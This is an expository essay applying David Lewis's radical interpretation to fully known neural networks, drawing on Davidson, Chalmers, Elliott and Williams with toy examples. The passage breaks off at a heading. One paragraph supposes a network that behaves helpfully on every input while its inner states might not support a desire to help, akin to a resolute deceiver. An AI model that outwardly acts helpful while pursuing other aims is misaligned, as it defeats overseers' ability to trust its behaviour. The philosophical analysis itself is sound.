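# Lewis's Radical Interpretation Applied to a Fully Known Neural Network

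## Lewis's question and what is known about a network

Radical interpretation is the problem of working out what a subject believes, desires and means from physical information alone. The philosopher Donald Davidson named the problem in a 1973 article about how an interpreter could understand a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language. David Lewis broadened it in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where he imagined a subject called Karl about whom every physical fact is available, and asked what those facts determine about Karl's mind.

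Lewis's procedure can only be a thought experiment for a human Karl, since nobody has close to all the physical facts about a person. But developers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. So it makes sense to apply the procedure, which Lewis wrote with humans in mind, to a network and see which beliefs and desires it would assign, and whether it would settle on any.

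### The problem of Karl

Lewis counts a wide range of facts about Karl as physical. They include how Karl moves, what forces he exerts, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, and the same facts about each of his parts, down to the charges on the particles. They cover his past as well as his present. They also include causal and counterfactual facts about what depends on what inside him and what he would have done had things gone differently. Even fairly abstract facts count, such as that Karl has some states, whatever they are made of, that stand in a certain pattern of causes and effects. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, defends Lewis's theory and adds Karl's environment and evolutionary ancestry to the list. Elliott excludes only facts that already involve a mental or semantic notion.

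Lewis wants to use these facts to solve for three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in the interpreter's language, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in Karl's own language, and the meanings of Karl's sentences, which for Lewis are mainly the conditions under which they are true. Suppose the interpreter speaks English and Karl speaks Pig Latin. An answer of the first kind is that Karl believes snow is white. An answer of the second kind is that he accepts the sentence "owsnay isyay itewhay", which one could know without knowing what it means. An answer of the third kind is that this sentence is true just when snow is white, which connects the first two answers.

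Each entry in the list of attitudes has a time and a degree, because Karl changes his mind and believes some things more firmly than others. Lewis included only belief and desire, hoping that fear, intention, hope and the other attitudes would turn out to be patterns of those two. He was ready to add any that did not.

Lewis asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" He was explicit that he was not asking how anyone could find out about Karl, so "solve for" is misleading in that respect. He described a mighty knower who starts with all the physical facts and advances to all the mental ones, but only to dramatize the question. A real investigator's limited time, memory and data have no bearing on what makes it true that Karl wants a drink.

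The question presupposes that the physical facts settle the mental ones, so far as anything does. Lewis called this a minimal materialism. It implies that two Karls who were exactly alike physically could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. The doctrine is minimal because it does not require that talk of belief be translatable into the language of physics, and because it would hold even if Karl had an astral body, provided the physical facts included the physics of astral bodies. It also allows for indeterminacy, since two conflicting interpretations that were equally correct for one Karl would be equally correct for his duplicate.

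None of this requires Karl to have sentences written in his head. On Elliott's reading, Lewis treats the contents of beliefs and desires as a kind of index, and compares them to the numbers people assign to temperatures. Those numbers are useful because relations among them mirror relations of hotter and colder, and nothing in a pan of hot water stands for the number 80. Similarly, a total state of belief and desire gets its content from its place in a network of causes and effects. If one such state normally produces more coffee-seeking than another, the interpreter should, other things equal, index it with a greater desire for coffee. An interpreter can therefore ask what an artificial network believes without first locating a stored sentence, or a component that is the belief that it is raining.

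Elliott also warns that the 1974 paper has caused much confusion about Lewis's view, which Lewis developed over two decades in a dozen or so articles. The 1974 paper is the best place to find his question, but his later writings matter at least as much for the answer.

### Davidson's starting point

Davidson's interpreter starts with more evidence than Lewis's, already knowing that a speaker holds certain sentences true in certain circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the example of a speaker who holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining nearby. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter can know this much without knowing which truth the speaker takes the sentence to express.

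Interpretation is difficult because whether people hold a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe about the world. The interpreter could work out either from the other, but initially knows neither. Davidson used the principle of charity to get started. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, this principle directs the interpreter to credit speakers, wherever plausible, with beliefs that the interpreter considers true. The interpreter therefore provisionally takes "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining, and further utterances support or undermine that guess.

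Stalnaker (2004) notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. The paper treats Davidson's problem as part of a larger one. Davidson takes as given Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's own language. Lewis asks what determines those beliefs, and he counts them among the unknowns because holding a sentence true is already an attitude. He also suspected that Davidson's problem alone might be severely indeterminate even if the whole problem had a fairly determinate solution, because Davidson's approach makes too little use of what Karl does when he is not talking. Lewis was inclined to determine beliefs and desires first, treating speech as one sort of behavior among others, and then meanings.

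This difference matters a good deal for networks. A language model, which is a network that produces text, may print "Paris is the capital of France". The given physical fact is that it printed a string. It may hold the sentence true, or it may only be continuing a text in the most likely way, and Davidson's method needs that settled before it can start. Many other networks, such as one that steers a vehicle, have no sentences to hold true. Lewis's version of the problem applies to both kinds of network.

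Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the contrast differently. He says that Davidson's interpreter must work from behavior alone, while Lewis's may look inside. He is right that only Lewis's interpreter is given the inner mechanism. But Davidson's interpreter also starts with facts about which sentences the speaker holds true, which go beyond raw behavior and which Lewis's interpreter is not given.

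### What a neural network is

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the inputs, into another, the outputs. The inputs might record the brightness of each point in a photograph or encode the words of a question. Simple components called units process them in stages, or layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing any negative total with zero, to produce its activation, which it passes to the units of the next layer. The activations of the last layer are the network's outputs.

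A unit might have two inputs, with weights of 2 and −3. If the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5, and the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the total is −1 and the activation drops to zero. A large network has billions of weights, and the networks behind language models include some more elaborate operations, but every step is explicit arithmetic like this.

Developers set a network's weights by training it, not by choosing them one by one. They usually start with random weights, run the network on an example, and measure how far the output falls short of some target. A procedure then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the shortfall. After a vast number of repetitions, the network does well at the task. The weights then usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input.

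Chalmers connects this with an old distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because the person holds it even while asleep. An occurrent attitude is active at the moment, such as the judgment someone makes on glancing at a medal table. Chalmers places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. This is a reasonable first guess about where to look, but it does not yet determine the content of any state.

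### What the weights settle

The weights, taken together with the wiring diagram and the rule each unit follows, supply an important part of Lewis's physical facts in full. They fix what the network would do with every possible input, including the ones it will never receive. For a human Karl, the facts about what he would have done in other circumstances are the hardest to come by. For a network, one can change the input and run the arithmetic again. The same goes for dependences among the inner parts. If the question is whether some activation in the third layer makes a difference to the output, an experimenter can set it to another value and recompute everything downstream. (Where a system picks its output partly at random, as language models often do, the weights fix the probability of each output and leave the draw open.)

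A full description of a network fixes its response to every possible input, but no one will ever run the network on all of them. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236. This would be a problem for an investigator, but Lewis's question is about what the responses determine, so it doesn't require anyone to list them.

Other physical facts, such as the training history, are missing from the weights altogether. Two different courses of training could in principle end in the same weights, and someone could type in the same numbers by hand, in which case the network would have no training history.

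The weights also don't specify the network's causal links to its surroundings. Suppose one copy of a network receives numbers from a camera in a greenhouse and another from a computer game. Given the same numbers, the two copies do exactly the same thing, even though the numbers are caused by tomatoes in one case and software in the other. Nor do the weights specify what the outputs do, such as whether they open a vent or move a figure on a screen.

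Minimal materialism rules out a mental difference only between networks alike in all physical facts, including their history and surroundings. It therefore does not imply that two networks with the same weights have the same beliefs.

Philosophers disagree about how much the surroundings matter. According to externalism, the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment. In Hilary Putnam's standard example, a planet is just like Earth except that its lakes are filled with a different substance that looks exactly like water. An inhabitant's thoughts would be about that substance and not about water, even if the inhabitant were exactly like someone on Earth inside. Chalmers concludes that if externalism is correct, a network's computational states are probably not enough to determine its attitudes. The interpreter could then use facts about the environment as well, or settle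 for narrow content, the part of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. A narrow interpretation would use "the clear liquid around here" where a fuller one would use "water".

Lewis took the narrow option. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he explained that he was after the kind of belief that governs behavior, is "in the head", and depends on brain states and their causal roles. His example was Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city under the name "Londres". Pierre's psychology, in this sense, does not include the fact that the city is London. If the name had reached him from Bristol instead, with everything inside him the same, the interpretation should have assigned him the same beliefs.

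Lewis's interpreter can get further with a network's weights and activations than an externalist could, but he also needs the network's history. One of Lewis's constraints, charity, requires comparing a subject's beliefs with the evidence and training the subject has had. A fully known network, in the sense Lewis's problem requires, therefore comes with a record of its training and an account of what its inputs and outputs connect to, as well as its weights.

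### Computational interpretation

Chalmers calls the resulting version of the problem computational interpretation. One starts from the computational facts about a system, meaning the algorithm it runs and the states it is in, together with relevant facts about its environment, and works out its attitudes. For a neural network, Chalmers counts its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs, and history among the computational facts. This list leaves out the charges on the particles in the computer chip. The omission should make little difference if, as Lewis held, what matters about a state is its causal role, since different hardware can run the same network.

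Chalmers's practical goal is thought logging, in which a second system would take these facts as input and produce a running list of the first system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log records a goal of winning, then a judgment, held with confidence 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then a goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log is impossible if, as seems likely, the system has infinitely many attitudes. Anything that believes a proposition p arguably also believes, at least dispositionally, "p or q" for any other proposition q, and there are infinitely many such propositions. Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes or the most significant ones. He also notes that Lewis had already supplied a format for the entries, which includes the degree and the time.

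Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task. Chalmers replies that interpreting AI systems is more of a real-life task, because we can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm and of what the system would do under various conditions. He calls this a head start. We still need a theory for inferring attitudes from such facts, and Chalmers grants that nobody has a complete one. The main reason to try Lewis's constraints on a network is that they are a candidate for such a theory.

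One could fairly object that a network may have no mind, and so no attitudes to log. Chalmers avoids this objection by using a broader notion of attitude, on which a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. Lewis does not need the broader notion, because he counts a system of states as beliefs and desires if it conforms, more or less, to the principles of the common-sense theory of persons. His procedure should therefore determine whether a network has beliefs and desires, without our having to decide beforehand.

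### Credence, value and the question

Applying the procedure requires expressing beliefs and desires as numbers. A credence is a degree of belief, ranging from 0 when the subject is certain that something is false to 1 when it is certain that it is true. A value, often called a utility, is a degree of desire. A credence function C and a value function U together make up a belief–desire assignment, written (C, U). The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will occur.

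Suppose Karl has credence 0.3 that it will rain. He puts a value of 10 on staying dry with his hands free, 8 on carrying an umbrella in any weather, and 0 on getting soaked. Then his options compare as follows:

- Carry the umbrella: 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 8 = 8
- Leave it at home: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

Carrying it has the higher expected value, so if Karl does carry it, this assignment makes sense of what he did. If his credence in rain were only 0.1, leaving it at home would have the higher expected value, 9 to 8. The zero and the unit of value are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling all of Karl's values, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change how the options compare, so assignments that differ only in these ways count as the same.

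Assignments that really differ can also lead to the same act. A Karl who is certain of sunshine but likes holding an umbrella will carry one too. Behavior on a single morning cannot distinguish the two Karls, so the constraints are meant to help by using all the other physical facts.

A network's activations change with every input, so a single pair (C, U) is unlikely to fit every occasion. In the 1983 postscripts, Lewis asked for a scheme of interpretation that assigns attitudes to a subject as a function of its total physical state at the moment. For a network with fixed weights, such a scheme would give a pair for each possible pattern of activations.

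The question is whether any assignment of beliefs and desires meets the constraints for a given network, and whether only one does. Lewis took it as a well-confirmed claim of common sense that some system of beliefs and desires fits nearly every human being, but no comparable claim about networks has been confirmed in this way. He left open whether there is one correct solution or many, and how different two correct ones could be. Two solutions might differ only slightly over some credence. Or one might attribute to the chess network a desire to win, and the other a desire to play whatever move a strong player would choose, with no interest in the result.

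## The constraints Lewis proposed in 1974 and how he revised them

Lewis listed six principles for choosing between rival assignments like the two for the chess network. He took them from the common-sense theory of persons, which is what everyone tacitly assumes about how people's beliefs, desires and words relate to one another and to what people perceive and do. He wanted nothing on the list that went beyond common sense, because he thought a theorist who defined belief and desire by some specialist finding about the brain would no longer be discussing the concepts ordinary people share. He did not regard the list as final. The principles overlap, some may be redundant, and he allowed that he might have overlooked important ones.

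### The six principles

In 1974, Lewis used each principle to limit one of the three things he wanted to solve for, or to relate them to one another or to the physical facts.

| Principle | What it constrains |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl's attitudes in our language, alone or in relation to the physical facts |
| Rationalization | The relation between those attitudes and his behavior, which is among the physical facts |
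| Truthfulness | The relation between his attitudes in our language and the meanings of his sentences |
| Generativity | The meanings alone |
| Manifestation | The relation between the physical facts and his attitudes in his own language (and, slightly, his attitudes in ours) |
| Triangle | The relation among his attitudes in our language, his attitudes in his own, and the meanings |

Charity requires the interpreter to represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, with allowances for evidence or training that would have misled anyone. Lewis had interpreters use their own opinion of what Karl ought to believe and desire, since he saw no advantage in going by an opinion one doesn't hold.

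Rationalization requires the assigned attitudes to provide good reasons for what Karl does. If his arm goes up at noon, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. Lewis hoped to make this exact with the sort of calculation that favored carrying the umbrella. The interpreter lists the mutually exclusive ways Karl could have behaved, and the way he did behave must have the highest expected value, or tie for it. The attitudes must therefore be coherent enough to yield expected values. Lewis held that decision theory, without its frills, only systematizes platitudes about belief, desire and choice that people already accept, so using it does not bring in the kind of specialist science he wanted to keep out.

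Lewis used "behavior" to mean raw behavior, which is bodily movement described in physical terms. Karl's raw behavior includes the paths his fingers follow and the forces they exert, but not his signing a check. Whether he is signing one depends partly on his intentions, which the interpreter doesn't yet know.

The other four principles concern language. Truthfulness ties meanings to attitudes through the social practice of speaking. Suppose Karl's "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Then Karl should want not to utter it unless one is present, believe that the people he talks with want the same, and believe that a lion is present when he hears one of them utter it. He should also believe that they respond to the word as he does, and that they expect all this of him or at least don't expect the contrary. Lewis called this pattern a convention of truthfulness.

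Manifestation requires that Karl's beliefs, as expressed in his own language, normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. Generativity requires that a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, yield the meanings of all his sentences. The triangle principle requires his attitudes to be the same whether they are expressed in his language or ours. If "owsnay isyay itewhay" is true in the same conditions as "snow is white", Karl cannot believe one to degree 0.9 and the other to degree 0.4.

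### Attitudes first, then language

Lewis compared three methods of applying the principles. Method 1 borrows as much as it can from Davidson. The interpreter uses charity to make a rough guess at Karl's attitudes. Setting aside occasions when Karl seems to have a motive to deceive, the interpreter then infers his beliefs, as expressed in his own language, from what he is disposed to say. The interpreter next takes up Davidson's own problem, revising the guessed beliefs and assigning meanings at the same time while trading charity off against a simple grammar. Only then does the interpreter use the rest of Karl's behavior to determine his desires. If the revised attitudes change the interpreter's view of when Karl was being deceptive, the interpreter repeats the process until the answer is stable.

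Lewis doubted that Method 1 was adequate because it makes no use of truthfulness and uses rationalization to constrain Karl's desires but not his beliefs.

He was inclined to favor Method 2, which goes in almost the opposite order:

1. Work out all of Karl's attitudes in our language from rationalization and charity. The physical facts supply both his behavior and his life history of evidence.
2. Use the attitudes that concern speech to work out what his sentences mean, satisfying truthfulness and, as well as possible, generativity.
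3. Combine the attitudes with the meanings, by the triangle principle, to get his attitudes in his own language.

Manifestation then takes care of itself, because it follows from truthfulness, the triangle principle and the rationalization of what Karl says.

Step 1 produces the belief–desire assignment (C, U). The later steps use it without revising it, so an interpreter who wants to know only what a network believes and desires can stop there. At step 1 the interpreter treats speech like any other behavior, because they don't yet know what any of the words mean. When a language model prints "Paris is the capital of France", the interpreter asks which beliefs and desires would make that output better than the alternatives, just as they would when a steering network turns the wheel left. The interpreter can't use the sentence's meaning to answer this, because on Method 2 the meaning depends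 on the beliefs and desires.

Lewis hoped that one could solve for the attitudes separately, as this order of work requires, without losing any determinacy, but he did not claim to know it. The fallback is Method 3, a "holistic non-method" in which the interpreter tries to satisfy all six principles at once. Lewis thought this would be no great defeat, since his mighty knower would not mind trying every complete solution in turn. The choice of method could still matter for a language model. Two assignments of attitudes might satisfy rationalization and charity equally well, while only one of them led to meanings with a simple grammar. Under Method 3, generativity would then break a tie that Method 2 leaves in place. If a network has no language, the four linguistic principles do not apply, and only rationalization and charity constrain the interpretation.

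### Where Lewis expected indeterminacy

Lewis accepted that some questions about Karl may have no single right answer. Some of this indeterminacy comes from the grammar behind whole sentences. The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that knowing when every sentence is true may not settle what the parts of those sentences mean. A word that an interpreter translates as "rabbit" might instead mean "undetached part of a rabbit", with compensating changes in the translation of other words, and each sentence would still be true in the same circumstances. Lewis thought it hopeless to deny this indeterminacy unless something more than generativity constrains the grammar, but it doesn't affect which beliefs and desires Karl has.

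Indeterminacy of compromise does affect them. It can arise when no solution satisfies all the constraints and different ways of balancing the constraints favor different solutions. Lewis's example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Rationalization favors giving the thief a strong desire to steal, because he keeps stealing, while charity favors a desire to leave other people's property alone. There may be several equally good compromises.

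Lewis then asked whether two solutions could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. He resisted this possibility, writing, "Here is the place to hold the line." He knew of no convincing example. Even if someone proved that the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions that differed in more than the grammar, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He found it more credible that philosophers had misconceived the whole problem than that such indeterminacy was real.

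### Could anything refute uniqueness?

This protects uniqueness from objection to some extent, because no result about a particular list of constraints can refute the claim that the complete list, whatever it contains, allows only one perfect solution.

A claim that a particular list of constraints is sufficient can be refuted, and Lewis later refuted one himself. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he considered constraints that only require attitudes to fit a subject's evidence and behavior. Using a simplified model, he showed that one can turn any reasonable assignment of attitudes into a perverse one that makes sense of the same behavior after the same evidence. He concluded that interpretation needs further constraints, as he had said in 1974 he would.

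Any missing constraint would also have to belong to the common-sense theory of persons. That theory is tacit, so people may be unable to list its principles, but Elliott quotes a letter in which Lewis said they should be able to recognize a principle as something they had believed all along once somebody explained it to them. An interpreter couldn't break a tie by choosing the assignment that takes fewer words to write down, unless that rule had some basis in how people already understand each other. If a long search turned up only artificial tie-breakers, Lewis's position would become hard to defend, though not strictly refuted.

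Moving from Karl to a network raises a bigger difficulty. Lewis had an independent reason to expect a determinate answer for humans. He called it a "Moorean fact", more certain than any philosophical argument against it, that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation. So something must make it determinate, even if nobody has identified what. Most people would be as confident that they want coffee and not some bizarre substitute. Nobody has a comparable starting point for a network. If two assignments suit the chess network perfectly, a constraint may be missing, or there may be no fact about which assignment is right. Anyone who thinks a network has a unique set of attitudes therefore has to argue for it.

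This question may also be more pressing for networks than for people. People are seldom consistent enough for any assignment to satisfy every constraint, so most human indeterminacy probably comes from compromising among the constraints. For a small network that never errs at a simple task, one assignment, and possibly more, could satisfy rationalization perfectly.

### From the subject to its inner states

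In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis wrote that he had stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", by asking about Karl as though he were the only one of his kind. In a 1991 letter, which Elliott quotes, Lewis also called the paper "too behaviouristic".

In the revised procedure in *New Work*, the interpreter first identifies the causal role of each of the subject's inner states, meaning what typically causes the state and what the state typically causes. Lewis described this role as covering what the state does in the subject now, at other times and in other possible circumstances, as well as what it does in other creatures of the same kind. The interpreter assigns contents to the states only after identifying their roles.

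The main constraints on content are principles of fit, which require a state's content to match its causal role. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. Beliefs and desires that make raising one's hand a good idea should typically cause that intention. If round things before the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the visual experience of something round, and it should typically lead the subject to believe that something round is there.

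Lewis added principles of humanity because fit alone doesn't rule out the perverse assignments. These principles create a presumption in favor of attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the subject's life. They count against bizarre basic desires, wild expectations about what the subject hasn't observed, and contrived contents.

Elliott gives a rough mapping from the old constraints to the new ones. Rationalization, the demand that attitudes make sense of behavior, became part of fit. Charity's requirement of a sensible response to evidence also went into fit, while its presumptions about basic desires and initial expectations went into humanity. Lewis also broadened what the constraints cover. As he worded them in 1974, rationalization covers only what Karl actually does, and charity only the evidence he has actually had. Fit also covers his evidence-counterfactual dispositions,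 that is, how he would behave after each possible sequence of evidence. In Elliott's example, Karl may fear clowns, and be disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes, even if he never encounters a clown.

This change matters a great deal for a network because its weights determine its response to every input. If a network has classified only ten photographs, an interpreter using the 1974 principle has very little behavior to make sense of. Fit also applies to how the network would have classified the far larger number of photographs it was never shown.

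In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis used a device of the philosopher Frank Ramsey to define belief by its causal role without circularity. Circularity is a risk because the role of a belief involves desires and the role of a desire involves beliefs. Suppose common-sense psychology included only three mental states, L, M and N. One writes down all the common-sense assumptions about their causes and effects, including their effects on each other, and replaces the three names with blanks. M is then the second state in a trio that jointly fills the blanks. This defines all three states together without naming any of them, so an interpreter can apply the definition to a subject without already knowing what the subject believes.

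The states that fill the blanks need not be brain states. Lewis mentioned a pattern of currents and charges on a silicon chip, and thought there might soon be artificial intelligences in which very different states played the same roles. A state deserves the name of a belief if it comes near enough to playing that belief's role, and if no state does, the name refers to nothing. What counts as near enough is vague, so there could be no definite answer to whether a particular network has beliefs. If two states in a subject played the same role equally well, Lewis leaned by 1994 toward calling the name ambiguous. This ambiguity is milder than the indeterminacy he had refused to accept, because it concerns which inner state is the belief and not what the belief is about.

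He also came to think that many beliefs are about oneself in a way that no description of the world captures. Someone could know every fact about which people exist and what they are like without knowing which of them he is. Lewis therefore took the content of a belief to be a property that the believer ascribes to itself. Two copies of a steering network in different cars could then share the belief that there is an obstacle ahead, even if that belief is true in one car and false in the other.

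### Was Lewis an interpretivist?

Interpretivism, as the term is used here, is the view that to have a certain belief is to be a subject whose behavior, given its evidence, makes most sense if one assigns that belief. On this view, the belief need not be a particular state inside the subject.

Read by itself, the 1974 paper suggests such a view. Its principles apply directly to Karl and draw on his evidence and behavior, and the correct assignment is the one that best satisfies them. Elliott reports that many philosophers, including Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, have read Lewis this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* also describes Lewis's account of mental content as building on Davidson's interpretationism.

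Elliott considers the interpretivist reading of Lewis a myth. His best evidence is a passage of *Reduction of Mind* in which Lewis compares his view with behaviorism. A behaviorist interprets the subject by finding the beliefs and desires that best make sense of how the subject is disposed to behave, whereas Lewis interprets an inner state by finding those that best make sense of the behavior that state typically causes. Lewis called himself a "robust realist" about beliefs and desires, or at least about whole systems of them, and took them to be inner states that cause behavior.

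The two approaches can disagree about an unusual individual. Elliott quotes an example from the 1983 postscripts about someone called Karl. Karl is in two states that, in his kind generally, are best interpreted as a belief that one is a fool and a desire for fame. He then has that belief and that desire, even if the best interpretation of him alone would include neither.

According to Elliott, Lewis had held this view from the beginning. His first publication, in 1966, discusses a totally paralyzed person whose pain causes no behavior. It is still pain, because the same neural state plays the usual role of pain in other people. If so, its absence from the 1974 paper is puzzling. Lewis explained that he had granted Davidson too much common ground.

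Not all the evidence favors Elliott. He quotes a 1980 passage in which Lewis wrote that a credence function is yours, roughly, because you are disposed to act in the ways it rationalizes. The passage covers how you would have acted after different experiences, but it doesn't mention inner states. Stalnaker also attributes to Lewis a dispositional account, on which an agent's states have their contents because those contents would explain the agent's behavior as rational. On this account, the mechanisms that produce the behavior could be scattered through the brain, with no single part that represents anything.

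But Lewis says the 1980 passage is rough, and when he addressed the question directly, in 1983 and 1994, he took the position that Elliott attributes to him. The interpretivist reading is a fair account of the 1974 paper but a poor one of Lewis's considered view. Elliott grants that the label would fit if it meant only that standards of rationality help define belief and desire, a view Lewis held throughout.

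### Networks that respond alike

The dispute matters for two networks that have different weights but produce the same output for every possible input. If the interpretivist reading is right, attitudes depend on evidence and behavior, so the two networks have the same attitudes provided that they have also had the same evidence and training. If Lewis interprets inner states, differences between their mechanisms can give them different attitudes.

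In this example, two small networks each open a greenhouse vent whenever a thermometer reads above 25 degrees, and we assume that networks this simple can have attitudes. The first network has a single inner unit, which switches on above 25 degrees and opens the vent. The second has two inner units, one that switches on between 25 and 35 degrees and one that switches on above 35, and either one opens the vent.

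In the two-unit network, different temperatures cause different inner states, so these states are candidates for the contents "it is warm" and "it is very hot". The one-unit network responds to 30 and 40 degrees with the same inner state, so only its thermometer reading differs between the two temperatures. But different causes are not enough to establish different contents, because Elliott stresses that for Lewis a state's content depends on its effects as well as its causes, and both units have the same effect. The case for separate contents would be stronger if the two units also acted differently on some further unit, even if that unit did not affect the vent.

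A damaged network is a clearer case. Suppose a factory makes a thousand copies of the one-unit network, and in one copy the connection from the inner unit to the vent has a weight of zero. This copy never opens the vent, so it behaves exactly like a network in which every weight is zero. But when the greenhouse heats up, the damaged copy enters the state that opens the vent in the other 999. If that state amounts to believing that it is too hot and wanting it cooler in the other copies, it does in the damaged copy too, just as the paralyzed person's neural state is still pain. This argument assumes that the thousand copies form a kind, and it is not obvious how to sort networks into kinds.

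Lewis also allowed for the possibility of a resolute deceiver, who is disposed to behave in every circumstance as if he had different mental states. On the interpretivist reading, a deceiver who would never slip has the attitudes he pretends to have. Similarly, if a network would act helpfully on every possible input, and that behavior made most sense as a desire to help, then it would have that desire whatever went on inside it. On Lewis's later view, the network's inner states could in principle count against attributing that desire to it. But states that habitually violate the common-sense principles eventually stop counting as beliefs and desires.

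Not every inner difference matters. Lewis imagined two mechanical calculators of the same design, each with a switch that selects which of two registers will hold the carried digit. Even if the switches are set differently, he recommended saying that a state of the selected register plays the carrying role in both machines, rather than that a different state plays it in each. Developers can likewise reorder the units within a layer of a network, moving each unit's weights along with it, without changing any output. The states then occur in different places but have the same causal roles, so the network's attitudes should stay the same.

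## What counts as the network's evidence, options and actions

Lewis's constraints apply to a subject that receives evidence and chooses among options, but a network's weights determine only which numbers it outputs for given inputs. The interpreter has to decide what information the inputs carry for the network and what the network does by producing its outputs, and different decisions can lead to opposite conclusions about what the network wants.

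Suppose a network plays a simple computer game. Its input is the brightness of every point on the screen, and its output determines which key the game registers. Engineers call such a network a policy because it determines what to do in each situation. The player sometimes comes across a closed chest. Three in four chests hold gold, which earns the player 10 points if they open the chest, and the rest hold a trap, which loses the player 20. Walking past a chest scores nothing. The game sets each chest's contents in advance, but all closed chests look the same. After training, the network opens every chest it comes across.

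One interpreter takes the network's evidence to be the picture on the screen. The picture doesn't show what is in the chest, so the network should have credence 0.75 in gold and 0.25 in a trap. If it values outcomes at their scores, opening the chest has an expected value of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5, against 0 for walking past. On this interpretation, the network wants gold, dislikes traps and takes a sensible risk by opening the chest.

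Another interpreter takes the evidence to be the state of the game, which includes what is in the chest. On this reading, the network is sometimes certain that a chest holds a trap and opens it anyway. That makes sense only if it values falling into a trap at least as highly as walking past. So the best assignment now includes a tolerance for traps, although training deducted points for them. Both interpreters have the same weights, behavior and constraints.

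The second interpreter is wrong, because nothing inside the network varies with what a closed chest holds. Other such choices are harder to settle, and some philosophers argue that no one could make them without already knowing what the subject believes.

### The circularity objection

Lewis wrote as if Karl's life history of evidence were among the physical facts. Which light reaches Karl's eyes is a physical fact, but what evidence it gives him seems to depend on his mind. In a passage that Elliott quotes, the philosopher Adam Pautz objects that Karl's evidence helps determine what he believes, so something other than his beliefs must determine what evidence he has, such as causal connections to the world.

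Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, turn the worry into a test for any physical account of the mind. The account may explain one kind of mental state by another, but it must eventually reach a kind that depends directly on the physical facts. They argue that an interpreter can't start with charity. To work out how confident Karl should be in a hypothesis after some evidence, the interpreter needs the content of the evidence and how likely Karl already thought the hypothesis was, given that evidence. The interpreter has neither at the outset. In the game, the interpreter must know that a certain array of brightness values indicated a chest to the network, and how strongly the network already associated chests with gold. Knowing that the array arrived isn't enough. They add that a complete record of evidence and training wouldn't help, because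 it wouldn't settle how Karl interpreted the evidence or what he believed before he had any.

Options raise a similar difficulty. Karl may be able to do something at will but never consider it because he doubts that he can, so the acts on the interpreter's list may differ from the ones Karl is choosing among. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make this point about one standard decision theory. They also note that to apply the theory, the interpreter must divide up the possible states of the world so that Karl thinks his acts make no difference to how likely each one is. The interpreter would therefore already need to know something about Karl's beliefs.

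One form of the objection is weaker for networks. People sometimes see what they expect to see, so their beliefs can alter their experiences. A network's beliefs don't alter the values in an array of pixels it receives. The problem returns if the evidence is instead an inner state that the array causes, because in a network with memory that state may also depend on what came before.

### Fixing perception and action first

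J. Robert G. Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) avoids the circle by working in stages. Pautz's (2021) critical discussion of the book illustrates the stages with Sally, a human ancestor without language who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. The first stage determines the contents of her perceptions and decisions, which Williams calls source intentionality. He does this with biological functions, following Karen Neander. One of Sally's inner states has the function of being caused by a red, round thing, so it represents that such a thing is there. Another has the function of moving her hand in a certain direction, so it is a decision to move her hand that way.

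The second stage finds the beliefs and desires that make Sally most rational, given those perceptions and decisions. Believing that there is a tomato in front of her makes her more rational than believing that there is a chunk of mud. The mud belief could also explain her behavior if she wanted to eat mud, but seeing something red and round gives her no reason to hold it.

For a network, training would have to take the place of evolution. Perhaps training strengthened the connections from a certain unit because the unit was active when a chest was nearby and its effects then raised the score. We could then plausibly say that the unit has the function of indicating a chest, without mentioning any of the network's beliefs.

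This is a problem if functions depend on history, because a network whose weights someone typed in by hand would then have no functions. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, considers a similar case, an exact copy of Sally that forms by a random fluctuation of matter in a world with no other life. Nothing in the copy has a function, so he concludes that its experiences give it no reason to believe that something round is there. He mentions regular causal connections as another possible basis for functions, in which case the hand-typed network could acquire functions once it was connected to the game.

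Functions may also be too coarse to determine the content of every state. Williams considers two spatial relations that coincide throughout the surroundings of a thinker and all her ancestors. He thinks there is a fair chance that any state with the function of responding to one also has the function of responding to the other, so he relies on the second stage to choose between them. The same problem could easily arise in training, where two features of a game may always occur together.

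### Solving for everything together

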